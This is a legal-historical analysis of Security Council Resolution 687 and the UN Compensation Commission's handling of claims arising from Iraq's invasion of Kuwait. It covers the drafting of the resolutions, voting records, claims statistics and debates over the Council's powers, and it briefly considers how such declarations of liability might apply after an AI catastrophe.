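# Declaring liability before claims are heard: Security Council Resolution 687, mass-claims bodies and AI catastrophes

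## What a claims body must decide before it can award compensation

A mass-claims body is a commission or tribunal that decides a very large number of compensation claims arising from one event or conflict. Such bodies are a kind of international claims commission. In *Launching an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*, Giorgetti, Kliuchkovsky and Pearsall (2022) count more than 400 of these commissions, large and small, since the Jay Treaty of 1794 between the United States and Great Britain. One of them, the United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC), received almost 2.7 million claims against Iraq for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait.

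The UNCC never had to decide whether Iraq was responsible. In April 1991, before the UNCC existed, the UN Security Council had declared in Resolution 687 that Iraq was liable for the direct losses the invasion had caused. Such an advance declaration of liability is a binding statement, made before anyone examines a claim, that a named party must compensate for a defined kind of loss. It saves the people who later decide the claims a good deal of work. Knowing what a claims body ordinarily has to decide makes it easier to judge how much work such a declaration saves, and whether anyone could make a similar one after a catastrophe involving AI.

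### Five questions and one worker's claim

An award of compensation normally rests on the answers to five questions:

1. Who did the thing that caused the harm?
2. Was it wrongful?
3. Did it cause this claimant's loss?
4. What is the loss worth in money?
5. Who pays?

Suppose a Sri Lankan driver works for a building firm in Kuwait City when Iraqi troops arrive on 2 August 1990. Within two weeks the firm has stopped paying wages, men in uniform have taken the driver's car at a checkpoint, and somebody has emptied the driver's flat. The driver leaves by road for Jordan, flies home, and sues for the car, the furniture and the eight months of wages left on the contract.

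The driver is invented, but many people were in that position. A panel report in the United Nations Compensation Commission's *Letter dated 3 November 1994 from the President of the Governing Council* (1994) puts Kuwait's population before the invasion at about 2.14 million, of whom 1.3 million were foreign workers and their dependants. About nine in ten of these foreigners left in the months after the invasion.

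In an ordinary court, the driver would begin by proving who took the car and who looted the flat. The car is fairly easy, since the driver was there. The flat is harder, because the looters may have been soldiers, or neighbours who came once the police had gone, and any witnesses may now be abroad. Lawyers and investigators have to settle this from evidence. In this report, that task is called factual attribution, which means finding out which actor or system did the thing that caused the harm.

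The driver must also show wrongfulness. Taking a car at gunpoint is wrong under almost any law, but the driver needs to identify a particular rule that the defendant broke and that gives a private person the right to sue. Iraq's invasion broke the UN Charter's prohibition on the use of force, but states owe that obligation to one another, and a court in Colombo or London may well conclude that a driver cannot sue for its breach. The claim against the employer is different, because a firm that stops paying wages has broken a contract unless the arrival of a foreign army excuses it.

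A national court may dismiss a case against Iraq before hearing any evidence, because national courts generally decline to judge foreign states, which have sovereign immunity. Giorgetti and colleagues give this as one of three reasons why national courts are poorly suited to war claims. The others are the lack of a suitable right to sue and the risk that different courts will reach contradictory judgments about the same events.

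The lost wages raise the problem of causation. The firm may have closed because of the invasion, because of the trade embargo that followed it, or because it was already running out of money in July. Causes that together produce one loss, often due to different actors, are called concurrent causes. A court has to decide whether the defendant's share in them is enough for liability. A defendant might also argue that nobody ordered the driver to leave.

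A driver who wins on all of these points still has to value the loss, a step called quantification. A used car, some furniture and eight months' pay are easy enough to value with the receipts, payslips and contract, but this driver left those documents in the flat.

An award compensates claimants only if someone pays it. If a state ignores a judgment against it, the judgment is worth little unless the state has property the court can reach. Payment isn't guaranteed even when two states have agreed to set up a claims commission. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission awarded about $163 million to Eritrea and about $174 million to Ethiopia after their war, but according to Giorgetti and colleagues, neither government ever received the money.

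The invasion of Kuwait led to lawsuits in ordinary courts. British Airways flight 149 landed in Kuwait City just as the invasion began, and Iraq took its passengers hostage. Seven of them brought a test case against the airline for negligence at the High Court in London, The Independent reported. In 2024, 94 passengers and crew filed a claim in the same court against both the airline and the British government, and DW reported that they accused both of "deliberately endangering" civilians. Such cases are mainly about who besides Iraq was at fault, and passengers were still pursuing that question in court 34 years after the plane landed.

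### When the defendant is a state

States act only through people, so international law needs rules on whose conduct counts as a state's. They are part of the law of state responsibility, which covers when a state has committed a wrongful act and what it owes as a result. The standard statement of these rules is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law. The articles appeared ten years after Resolution 687, but lawyers generally regard most of them as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

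Under article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or failure to act is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 31 then obliges the state to make full reparation for the material or moral injury the act caused. Reparation may mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction", such as an apology. Compensation covers any damage that can be valued in money, including lost profits so far as the claimant can establish them.

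Legal attribution means treating the conduct of a person or body as the conduct of a state. In the driver's case, the soldiers' taking of the car is an act of Iraq under article 4, because an army is an organ of the state. Under article 7 it remains one even if the soldiers exceeded their orders, provided they were acting as soldiers at the time. Neighbours who loot a flat are not a state organ, so their looting becomes Iraq's act only in special circumstances, such as when Iraq instructed, directed or controlled them (article 8).

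Legal attribution therefore depends on factual attribution. The rules give clear results for soldiers and for neighbours, but they do not help a court that cannot find out which of the two emptied the flat.

### The Security Council

The Security Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Under Chapter V of the UN Charter, it has fifteen members. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, which includes all UN member states, elects the other ten for two-year terms. A non-procedural decision needs nine votes in favour, and the Charter requires the permanent members to concur, so any one of the five can veto it by voting against it.

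The Security Council's members are governments, and they vote with their alliances and interests in mind. The Council's decisions still bind other states, because every UN member has agreed under article 25 of the UN Charter to carry them out.

The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Under article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade or communications (article 41), and if those are inadequate it may take military action (article 42). Chapter VII contains nothing about compensation or deciding which state is liable to whom.

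### The UN Compensation Commission

Iraq occupied Kuwait for about seven months, until a UN-authorised military coalition drove Iraqi forces out. The Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991 as part of the terms for ending the war. On 20 May it created the UNCC and a fund to pay claimants.

The UNCC's Governing Council, which set the rules and approved the awards, had the same fifteen member states as the Security Council at any given time. But the permanent members had no veto on the Governing Council, as Kazazi (2018), a former head of the UNCC's secretariat, points out in *United Nations Compensation Commission and Liability for Use of Force*. In practice, the Governing Council made all 277 of its decisions by consensus, as Gaffey (2022) reported in *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*.

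Nineteen panels of commissioners, experts in fields such as law, accountancy, insurance and engineering, examined the claims, supported by more than 300 staff at the busiest time. Governments filed claims on behalf of their citizens and companies. Iraq paid through a fund that at first received 30 per cent of its oil export revenue. The Security Council cut that share to 25 per cent in 2000 and 5 per cent in 2003, and by the end it was 3 per cent.

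The United Nations Compensation Commission publishes its results by category. With the subcategories for companies and governments added together, they come to this:

| Category | Claims submitted | Claims successful | Sought ($ billion) | Awarded ($ billion) | Share awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: departure from Iraq or Kuwait (fixed sums) | 923,158 | 852,499 | 3.46 | 3.15 | 91% |
| B: serious injury, or death of a close relative (fixed sums) | 5,734 | 3,935 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 67% |
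| C: individuals' losses up to $100,000 | 1,738,237 | 672,452 | 11.50 | 5.19 | 45% |
| D: individuals' losses above $100,000 | 11,915 | 10,343 | 16.54 | 3.35 | 20% |
| E: companies | 6,694 | 4,105 | 84.88 | 26.61 | 31% |
| F: governments and international organisations | 393 | 285 | 236.13 | 14.08 | 6% |
| Total | 2,686,131 | 1,543,619 | 352.53 | 52.38 | 15% |

The total number of claims is a little misleading, because Egypt's central bank filed about 1.24 million of them in a single submission for workers who had been in Iraq, and fewer than one in five of those succeeded. Individuals made up more than 99 per cent of successful claimants, but companies, governments and international organisations received over three quarters of the sum awarded. One award, for oil that Kuwait could not produce and sell, came to $14.7 billion.

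Claimants before the UNCC received about 15 cents for every dollar they asked for, even though Iraq's liability was not open to dispute there. Some had no doubt asked for too much, but the figure also suggests how much disagreement about causation and value can remain once liability is settled.

Paying the claims took much longer than deciding them. The panels had finished by 2005, but the United Nations Compensation Commission did not pay the last instalment of the large oil award, $629 million, until 13 January 2022. On 22 February, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2621, which, according to the Commission, ended the Commission's mandate and made the claims process final.

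The Sri Lankan driver would have claimed from the United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) by filling in a form. The UNCC's *Criteria for Expedited Processing of Urgent Claims* (1991) offered $2,500 to anyone eligible who had left Iraq or Kuwait between 2 August 1990 and 2 March 1991 because of the invasion and could provide "simple documentation of the fact and date of departure". The driver would not have had to show how much the departure had cost. Claims for the car, the furniture and the wages fell under category C, which required evidence of the circumstances and amount of the loss, but only the reasonable minimum.

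The criteria covered losses from the breakdown of civil order in Kuwait as well as losses from the acts of Iraqi officials. The driver could therefore also claim for the furniture from the flat without knowing whether soldiers or neighbours had taken it.

The UNCC's staff confirmed more than 99 per cent of the first batch of 53,845 departure claims by matching them on a computer against arrival and departure records. The Governing Council approved the batch in October 1994 but had to tell the claimants to wait because the fund did not have enough money. The UNCC did not finish paying the departure claims that arrived on time until September 2000.

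According to Gaffey, the UNCC could do without a detailed review of each small claim partly because Iraq had accepted legal responsibility, and also because there were a huge number of claims and the sums at stake were modest. The UNCC did not need to investigate who had invaded Kuwait. Kazazi explains that claimants had only to show the extent of their loss and a direct link between it and the invasion.

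After an AI catastrophe, experts could disagree about which system caused the harm, or find that systems from several developers contributed to it. The Iraqi case therefore raises two problems. The first is how to establish causation, quantify losses and pay claims when a political body has already decided who committed the act and whether it was wrongful. The second is what a claims body can do when nobody can decide who was responsible or whether the conduct was wrongful.

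## How the Security Council declared Iraq liable

The Security Council took nearly seven months and four resolutions to settle its position on Iraq's liability. Some of the changes in wording between resolutions later determined which claimants got paid.

### A reminder during the occupation

The first statement of Iraq's liability came in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 674 (1990)*, adopted on 29 October 1990 while Iraqi troops still held Kuwait. Most of the resolution is about people in danger. Iraq had taken foreigners hostage and ordered embassies in Kuwait to close, and the Council demanded that Iraq stop mistreating civilians and let foreigners leave.

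Two paragraphs deal with compensation. In paragraph 8, the Council reminded Iraq that international law made it liable for any loss, damage or injury that the invasion and "illegal occupation" caused to Kuwait, other states, and their citizens and companies. In paragraph 9, it invited states to collect information about their claims. The Council did not say who would hear those claims or where the money would come from. Still, evidence disappears quickly in a war, so the invitation had some practical value even if nothing else came of the reminder.

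Thirteen members voted for the resolution and none voted against it. Cuba and Yemen abstained.

### Liability "in principle"

A month later the Council authorised Kuwait's allies to use "all necessary means" to get Iraq out. American-led bombing began on the night of 16 January 1991, and the allies suspended offensive operations on 28 February.

The Council met on the evening of 2 March to set out what Iraq had to do next. The American draft of *Resolution 686 (1991)* included a demand that Iraq "accept in principle its liability" for losses from the invasion and occupation. According to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Seventy-Eighth Meeting* (1991), the American ambassador then read out a few late changes, including the addition of "under international law" after "liability".

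Those three words distinguish owing compensation from merely losing a war. Graefrath (1995), in *Iraqi Reparations and the Security Council*, recalls that defeated peoples once paid tribute to the victors. The Treaty of Versailles called Germany's payments after the First World War "reparation", which implied responsibility for a wrong. But international law did not prohibit war in 1914, so Graefrath argues that the payments could not have been a legal consequence of waging one. By 1990 the UN Charter had banned the use of force, so Iraq could owe compensation for breaking that rule.

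Cuba proposed eighteen amendments to the draft. The Council voted on seventeen and adopted none. Hardly any members voted against them, but most abstained each time, and no amendment got more than six of the nine votes it needed. The resolution then passed by eleven votes to one, with Cuba against and China, India and Yemen abstaining.

Liability does not seem to have been the main objection. Yemen's ambassador complained that the draft contained neither a ceasefire nor an end to the embargo on food. India said a month later that it had abstained because the resolution left the conditions for a permanent ceasefire too open.

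Iraq told the UN Secretary-General on 3 March that it had agreed to fulfil its obligations under Resolution 686. But Kuwait's ambassador told the Council in April that Iraq had still not formally accepted the principle of reparations.

### The vote on Resolution 687

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* has 34 paragraphs, and only four of them, 16 to 19, deal with compensation and debt. The others cover matters such as the border with Kuwait, Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, sanctions and terrorism. Zaire's ambassador called the resolution the longest and most complex the Council had ever adopted.

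The Council adopted it on 3 April 1991 by twelve votes to one. Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Their reasons appear in the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Eighty-First Meeting* (1991):

- Ecuador objected only to the paragraphs on the border.
- Yemen accepted that international law made Iraq responsible for the war. Its ambassador thought that reparations were a matter for the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, and asked whether a neutral party should not decide the claims.
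- Cuba agreed that Kuwait had a legitimate right to full compensation, but argued that the UN Charter gave the Council no power to deal with it.

The three governments that withheld support disagreed with the majority about who should decide on compensation, and about other parts of the resolution. None of them defended the invasion or denied that Iraq owed something for it.

### Paragraph 16, phrase by phrase

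The declaration of liability is a single sentence, paragraph 16 of Resolution 687. It differs from the reminder of October 1990 in several ways:

| | Resolution 674 (October 1990) | Resolution 687 (April 1991) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "reminds" | "reaffirms" |
| Losses | Any loss, damage or injury | Any "direct" loss, damage or injury |
| Environment | No mention | Environmental damage and depletion of natural resources |
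| Who suffered the losses | Kuwait, other states, and their nationals and corporations | Foreign governments, nationals and corporations |
| Debts from before the invasion | No mention | Left to "the normal mechanisms" |
| Conduct described as unlawful | The occupation | The invasion and occupation |

Paragraph 16 "reaffirms" Iraq's liability, whereas paragraph 18 "decides" to create the compensation fund. "Reaffirms" presents the liability as something that already existed. This fits the ordinary law of state responsibility, under which the duty to make reparation arises without a ruling. Graefrath, who objects to much of the compensation scheme, accepts that paragraph 16 corresponds to this general duty. Although the paragraph worked as a finding in practice, the verb probably also made the text easier to vote for, because a government can restate the law without claiming to act as a judge.

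The phrase **"liable under international law"** determines which law applies. The Sri Lankan driver, for instance, did not have to find a rule in Iraqi or Kuwaiti law that would let a private person sue over an invasion. The phrase also ties Iraq's obligation to a legal wrong, as the American change to Resolution 686 had done.

The most important new word is **"direct"**, which the resolution does not define. Graefrath thinks the drafters obviously meant to exclude claims without a close enough causal link to the war, but the resolution does not say how close the link must be. Graefrath suggests that one could read the word as excluding lost profits and compound interest, or as narrowing the kinds of environmental damage that count. "Direct" also appears only once, before "loss", so a determined lawyer could argue that it does not limit "damage" or "injury". That reading would make little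 sense, because almost any loss can also be described as damage. The UNCC had to work out what "direct" meant claim by claim.

Paragraph 16 of Resolution 687 expressly includes environmental damage and the depletion of natural resources among the losses for which Iraq is liable. More than 500 Kuwaiti oil wells were on fire when the Council voted, according to the Soviet ambassador, and oil had polluted the sea. Graefrath describes the environmental wording as new in a statement of the duty to make reparation, and traces it to General Assembly resolutions about natural resources in Palestinian and other Arab territories under Israeli occupation. Those resolutions also asserted a right to compensation, but the Security Council never took steps to enforce it. A claims body might have treated polluted water or burnt oil as "damage" anyway, but the explicit wording made it hard for Iraq to argue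 that such losses fell outside its liability altogether.

In **"foreign Governments, nationals and corporations"**, "foreign" means not Iraqi. A Kuwaiti shopkeeper, a Sri Lankan driver and a British construction company could all have compensable losses, but an Iraqi family who lost their house in the war could not rely on this paragraph of the resolution. The list omits international organisations, although the UNCC later accepted claims from them.

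Cuba objected to the breadth of the phrase. Its ambassador said the sponsors had rejected an amendment from the Council's non-aligned members, and implied that the amendment would have reserved compensation for Kuwait. Cuba did not want to be generous to foreign companies while Iraqi civilians faced shortages under sanctions.

**Debts from before 2 August 1990.** Iraq already owed a great deal of money when it invaded. Paragraph 16 leaves debts and obligations that arose before the day of the invasion to "the normal mechanisms", such as negotiation or a lawsuit. A company still waiting to be paid for a bridge it had built in Iraq in 1988 kept its rights against Iraq, but it was not supposed to collect from the compensation fund. The Council gave such creditors some support in paragraph 17, where it declared Iraq's repudiation of its foreign debt void and demanded that Iraq keep up its payments.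 The UNCC's panels still had to decide when a debt had arisen.

Resolution 687 declared Iraq liable for losses "as a result of" its "unlawful invasion and occupation of Kuwait." With this wording, the Security Council answered two of the five questions a claims body normally faces. It identified Iraq as the state that acted, and it called the act unlawful. Resolution 674 had applied "illegal" only to the occupation, whereas "unlawful" in Resolution 687 naturally covers the invasion too. The words "as a result of" leave causation open.

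### From a declaration to a fund

Resolution 674 had only reminded Iraq of its liability, but in paragraph 18 of Resolution 687 the Council decided to create a compensation fund and a commission to administer it. Paragraph 19 gave the Secretary-General thirty days to propose how they should work. Iraq would contribute a percentage of the value of its oil exports, up to a ceiling that took account of the needs of its people and economy. The proposals also had to cover ways of checking claims and resolving disputes over them, so the Council expected arguments about individual claims even though it had already settled Iraq's general liability.

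On 20 May, the UN Security Council acted on the proposals by adopting *Resolution 692 (1991)*, which established the fund and the UNCC and placed the UNCC's Governing Council in Geneva. Fourteen members, now including Yemen and Ecuador, voted in favour, and Cuba abstained.

The opening of Resolution 692 lists Resolutions 674, 686 and 687 together as resolutions about Iraq's liability for "direct" loss, although the word did not appear in the liability paragraphs of 674 and 686. A reader who started with Resolution 692 could easily conclude that liability had been limited to direct loss since Resolution 674.

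Under the resolution, Iraq's contributions would come from oil exported after 3 April 1991 and from some earlier shipments that the embargo had held up. If Iraq ignored the Governing Council's decisions, the Security Council intended to keep or bring back the ban on importing Iraqi oil.

### Did Iraq consent?

In Resolution 687, the Security Council both imposed terms on Iraq and offered it a formal ceasefire. Under paragraph 33, the ceasefire would take effect once Iraq notified the UN that it accepted the terms. Iraq did so on 6 April 1991.

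Iraq's ambassador had explained its reservations to the Council before the vote. The ambassador spoke at length about the allied bombing, saying it had gone far beyond what the Council had authorised. Iraq reserved the right to claim reparations for that excess, and warned that making Iraq alone pay would cripple its recovery. The speech was angry, but the ambassador did not deny that Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

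Gaffey and Graefrath differ on whether Iraq's acceptance of 6 April amounted to consent. Gaffey, writing for the Governing Council three decades later, still described Iraq as having accepted legal responsibility. Graefrath is much more sceptical. The Security Council's authorisation to use force and the embargo were still in place, and Graefrath says of the similar acceptance in March that Iraq "had no choice".

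The law of treaties offers a useful comparison, even though Iraq's notification was not an ordinary treaty. Under article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, coercing a state by the threat or use of force voids the resulting treaty only if the threat or force violated the principles of the UN Charter. Article 75 also preserves treaty obligations that an aggressor state incurs because of measures that conform to the Charter. Iraq's defenders would therefore have to show that the threat against it was unlawful, even though the Council had authorised the allies to use force.

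It is unclear how much Iraq's consent matters. If the Council had the power to impose the compensation scheme, article 25 of the Charter required Iraq to comply whether or not it agreed. Consent matters most if the Council could lawfully authorise the war but could not impose the scheme by itself, because Iraq's agreement might then supply the missing authority. Even so, it would be awkward to rely on an agreement made under threat if the allies had no right to resume the war over compensation. Graefrath believes that they had no such right, and that Resolution 687 would not justify renewed force unless Iraq again attacked or threatened its neighbours.

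Iraq continued to object after this acceptance. On 27 May, a week after the Council created the UNCC, Iraq formally protested that the Council had made the UNCC both Iraq's adversary and "an arbitrator in its affairs". The Secretary-General had recommended that Iraq should see all the claims and be able to comment on them. According to Graefrath, the Council did not fully endorse this part of the report, and the UNCC's rules eventually let Iraq receive and comment on only summary reports. Iraq had a reasonable complaint here, because a state that is responsible for an invasion can still have good grounds to dispute the amount claimed for a particular factory.

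### What made the declaration possible

Some of the conditions present in the spring of 1991 were legal requirements, while others made the declaration easier to agree on or the awards easier to pay.

The law required both a wrongful act and a breach of the peace before the Council could declare Iraq liable. Breaking a trade agreement could in principle have made Iraq liable, but it would not normally have allowed the Council to act under Chapter VII. The invasion met both conditions, and the Council had already found a breach of the peace in Resolution 660, adopted the day Iraqi troops crossed the border.

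The obvious breach made it much easier for the Security Council to declare Iraq liable, although obviousness was not a requirement. Governments often argue about whether a use of force was self-defence, or whether another government invited the troops in. But Iraq had occupied Kuwait, another UN member, and announced that it was annexing the country, so no delegation needed an investigation to work out what had happened.

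Adopting Resolution 687 also legally required that no permanent member veto it. An abstention does not count as a veto, so Resolution 686 had passed even though China abstained. For Resolution 687, the sponsors accepted some amendments from China and other countries, and China voted in favour. The Soviet Union, for years one of Iraq's main arms suppliers, also voted in favour. Austria's ambassador remarked that such a resolution would have been impossible in earlier times. With the Cold War ending, the permanent members were unusually willing to work together.

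Paragraph 16 held only Iraq liable. Several states can be legally responsible for the same wrong, but having a single respondent kept the paragraph simple. If three states had invaded, the Council would have had to decide whether each owed the whole loss or only a share, and each might have had an ally on the Council.

The Charter does not require the accused state to admit the facts. The Council could have voted on disputed evidence, but some members would probably have wanted an inquiry first. No inquiry was needed because Iraq invaded Kuwait openly, with its regular army, and stayed for seven months.

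The Security Council told Iraq it was liable in October 1990, while Iraq still held Kuwait and before the allied campaign had begun, so declaring liability did not require a military victory. But that statement produced no fund and no payments. Iraq's defeat gave the Council a way to get Iraq's acceptance and to set up a system for collecting money.

Iraq could be held liable even if it could not pay, but compensating claimants required money, which Iraq could earn from oil. The British ambassador pointed out that Iraq had the world's second-largest unused oil reserves and argued that it could meet claims while still developing its economy. Because of the embargo, the Council also controlled whether Iraq could sell the oil. Even the resolution's sponsors did not expect oil revenue to cover every claim, and the American ambassador said that no fund would be large enough.

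For some years the fund received almost no money. In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell a limited amount of oil, with part of the proceeds going to the fund, but Iraq did not export oil on those terms. In October 1992 the Council ordered states that held frozen proceeds from Iraqi oil to transfer them to a UN account, from which the fund would receive its share. China abstained, calling the seizure of a country's frozen assets an extraordinary measure.

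The sponsors also reassured the Council's members that they were not setting a general rule. India's ambassador said the sponsors had described the situation as unparalleled since the UN began. The American ambassador told the Council that the resolution was "tailored exclusively to these circumstances". The Soviet ambassador, who had just voted for it, conceded that it was possibly "not an ideal precedent in all respects".

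## Whether the Council had the power to decide liability

The Security Council has only the powers that states gave it in the UN Charter, and the Charter does not mention compensation. Lawyers soon disagreed about whether Resolution 687 exceeded those powers. Some thought the Council had no power to declare any state liable. Others accepted the declaration but objected to the fund and the commission that followed it.

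### Three acts that are easy to confuse

The Council did three different things in its dealings with Iraq:

- It found a breach of the peace, in Resolution 660.
- It stated that Iraq owed compensation for the harm, most fully in paragraph 16 of Resolution 687.
- It set up the UNCC to decide particular claims, and a fund through which Iraq would pay them.

Finding a breach of the peace is the least controversial, because article 39 of the Charter directs the Council to make such findings. Such a finding is also not a ruling on legal fault. If two armies blundered into a border war that neither government had ordered, there would be a breach of the peace even if lawyers never agreed on who was to blame.

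To declare that a country owes compensation, the Council has to say that the country acted unlawfully. Deciding claims also requires it to say who gets how much, which negotiators or a court would normally settle. An argument against letting the Council set the compensation for a looted factory may therefore not apply to letting it declare who is liable for the looting.

### Earlier demands for compensation

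The Council had often said that a state should pay for an attack. Graefrath collects examples from the two decades before the invasion of Kuwait, including these six:

| Resolution | Event | What the Council said |
|---|---|---|
| 262 (1968) | Israeli raid on Beirut airport | Lebanon was "entitled to appropriate redress" |
| 290 (1970) | Invasion of Guinea | Portugal must pay "full compensation"; the Secretary-General should help Guinea assess the damage |
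| 387 (1976) | South African invasion of Angola | South Africa should meet Angola's "just claims" and restore seized equipment |
| 455 (1979) | Southern Rhodesian attacks on Zambia | "The responsible authorities" should pay "full and adequate compensation" |
| 487 (1981) | Israeli attack on Iraq's nuclear reactor | Iraq was "entitled to appropriate redress" |
| 527 (1982) | South African attack on Lesotho | South Africa must pay "full and adequate compensation" |

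The Council did not create a body to decide claims in any of these resolutions. It came closest with Guinea, when it offered the Secretary-General's help in assessing the damage. South Africa refused to pay Lesotho, and the Council had set up no fund from which Lesotho could collect.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 262 (1968)*, passed unanimously, noted that Israel had acknowledged responsibility for the destruction in Beirut. The Council used the same words about the Iraqi reactor in 1981, so Iraq had itself benefited from such a statement ten years before Resolution 687. In both cases Israel had admitted the attack, and the Council only had to add that the victim deserved redress.

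Attackers landed by sea at Conakry, the capital of Guinea, in November 1970, and Portugal denied any involvement. The Council sent a mission of its own members to investigate, and the mission concluded that Portuguese forces had taken part. The Council then condemned Portugal and demanded full compensation, with France, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States abstaining. So the Council was willing to state that a country owed compensation even when that country denied the facts, although it investigated first.

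Graefrath takes these resolutions as proof that the Council may confirm a duty to make reparation. In a passage he quotes, Vera Gowlland-Debbas, another international lawyer, points out that the Council had never linked its calls for compensation to decisions under Chapter VII, and had never involved itself in the amount. A government could therefore treat those calls as strongly worded recommendations. Iraq could not easily do the same with paragraph 16, because the Council adopted Resolution 687 under Chapter VII. The earlier resolutions are good evidence that the Council may say a state owes compensation, but weaker evidence that such a statement settles whether the state is liable.

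### Britain and France change their position

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 387 (1976)*, on South Africa's invasion of Angola, passed with nine votes, the minimum required. The Council's record of the debate shows that the Soviet Union was the only permanent member to vote for it. Britain, France and the United States abstained, along with Italy and Japan. China refused to take part in the vote because the text did not condemn Soviet intervention in Angola.

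The British ambassador gave several reasons for abstaining. The ambassador said that the Council was "not a court of law" and was the wrong place to decide compensation, and that under article 36 of the Charter states should generally take legal disputes to the International Court of Justice. South African troops had left Angola four days earlier, and the ambassador also saw little benefit in holding an inquest. The French ambassador agreed that the Council was not qualified to judge whether claims for damages were well founded.

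Pakistan's ambassador replied that the Council had not set an amount or a method of payment, which would be a court's duty. In the ambassador's view, South Africa owed compensation simply because it had sent its forces deep into Angola and kept them there for a time, however much damage they had done. Graefrath thinks Pakistan was right and that Britain and France had confused a general duty to pay with the merits of particular claims. This seems right, because Resolution 387 left the amounts for others to decide.

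In 1991, Britain and France sponsored Resolution 687, which led to a commission under the Council's authority that would do what their ambassadors had said in 1976 the Council was unfit to do. This time Yemen and Cuba objected. According to the UN Security Council's record of the debate, Cuba's ambassador, Ricardo Alarcón, who had also spoken at the 1976 meeting, remarked that such a long resolution did not mention the International Court of Justice even once. Yemen's ambassador read out the part of the Court's Statute that covers disputes about "the nature or extent of the reparation". According to Graefrath, the British ambassador never answered the question about the Council's powers, and instead warned against both forgetting compensation and crippling Iraq's economy.

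The change of position is embarrassing for Britain and France, but it does not show which position was correct. They had not been consistent before, either. Both voted in 1968 for the resolution on Lebanon's right to redress and in 1982 to demand compensation for Lesotho. They also had a political objection to the 1976 resolution, which criticised South Africa's intervention in Angola but not anyone else's.

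The practical problem with Yemen's alternative was that the Court probably could not have heard a case against Iraq. It can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and Iraq had made no general declaration accepting it. Only states can bring such cases, so the Sri Lankan driver would also have had to persuade Sri Lanka to sue.

### Objections to the claims scheme

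Graefrath's main argument rests on the difference between two chapters of the Charter. Under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, the Council can recommend a settlement but cannot impose one. Under Chapter VII it can give binding orders, but only to maintain or restore peace. Graefrath calls this a policing function, and on this argument it does not include deciding what a state owes for the damage it caused.

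By the time the Council created the UNCC, Iraqi troops had left Kuwait. Graefrath argues that Iraq and the claimant states should then have negotiated the sums or agreed on a court to decide them. The International Court of Justice had taken that approach in 1980, after Iranians took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. It held that Iran owed the United States reparation, but said it would settle the form and amount only if the two governments could not agree.

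Graefrath adds that the Council cannot give a body it creates a power that it lacks itself. If the Council could not decide how much Iraq owed a particular company, the UNCC could not either, and Iraq had no duty to obey the award. Article 25 does not create that duty, because states agreed there to carry out only decisions made "in accordance with the present Charter".

None of this invalidates paragraph 16. Graefrath concludes that the Council's power to confirm a duty to make reparation, and to describe its general scope, "does not raise any question".

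Graefrath also relies on the fact that the Council had never decided individual claims before. This is less convincing, because the Council left many of its powers unused during the Cold War. *The International Court of Justice and the Security Council* (1997), an article on whether judges can review the Council's decisions, counts only two cases of mandatory sanctions before 1990, against Rhodesia and South Africa. In the next six years the Council used them in relation to at least eleven countries. Its earlier inactivity did not mean that it lacked the power to impose sanctions. Still, the Charter expressly mentions economic sanctions but not deciding claims, so the lack of earlier practice is some evidence that the Council could not decide them.

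The objection to enforcement is harder to answer. The Council had imposed the embargo to get Iraq out of Kuwait, but kept it in place after Iraq left, partly to make Iraq comply with the compensation scheme. Graefrath notes that this also changed the effect of the veto. Any permanent member could have vetoed the embargo in 1990, but after Resolution 687 any of them could veto a decision to lift it.

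A defender of the scheme could argue that compensation helps to keep the peace. A government that has to pay for an invasion has less reason to try another, and a neighbour that receives nothing may retaliate. This is a reasonable argument for making Iraq pay Kuwait, but a less persuasive one for threatening an oil embargo to recover a foreign builder's unpaid invoice.

Hazel Fox, a British international lawyer, took a middle position in a 1992 paper that Graefrath quotes. Fox thought that Chapter VII could perhaps support creating the UNCC and its fund, but that deciding the claims belonged under Chapter VI and required a separate body or procedure. Whatever the legal basis, Fox argued, the process had to meet a minimum standard of fairness, which included letting Iraq argue its side on the facts and the law. The Council could have met at least this objection by giving Iraq a proper hearing,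 without changing the declaration of liability.

### Objections to the declaration itself

Some members of the International Law Commission went further in their debates on state responsibility in the early 1990s. Mohamed Bennouna described the Council as a political body that did not apply the law. He said that the Charter gave it no power to decide on a state's legal responsibility, and that it acted *ultra vires* (beyond its powers) when it did. If he was right, paragraph 16 was invalid, and so were the Council's earlier statements about Portugal and South Africa.

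Christian Tomuschat said that the Council had police functions and could never act as a court of law. But he also favoured a broad reading of Chapter VII, and wrote elsewhere that the Council should be able to decree the essential elements of a durable peace. These views are consistent if he objected mainly to the Council holding something like a trial. The Council can call an invasion unlawful without weighing the evidence for a million separate losses.

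Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, who was preparing the International Law Commission's draft rules on state responsibility, took a narrower view of the Council's power than Bennouna did. He argued that under the Charter the Council could determine that an act of aggression had occurred and say which state had committed it, but could not otherwise assess responsibility. He found Resolution 687 hard to justify, at least where the Council imposed reparation for war damage and laid down how to assess and pay it.

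On that view, the Council could say that Iraq had committed aggression against Kuwait, and Iraq's duty to compensate would follow from general international law. Hardly anyone disputed that duty, so it matters little whether the Council stated it. It would matter a great deal if governments agreed on what a state had done but disagreed about whether it was unlawful.

Arangio-Ruiz also anticipated the reply that the Council had acquired such a power by using it, and argued that anyone who makes this claim must prove that the practice had made new law. This is also a problem for Graefrath, whose defence of the declaration relies heavily on past resolutions.

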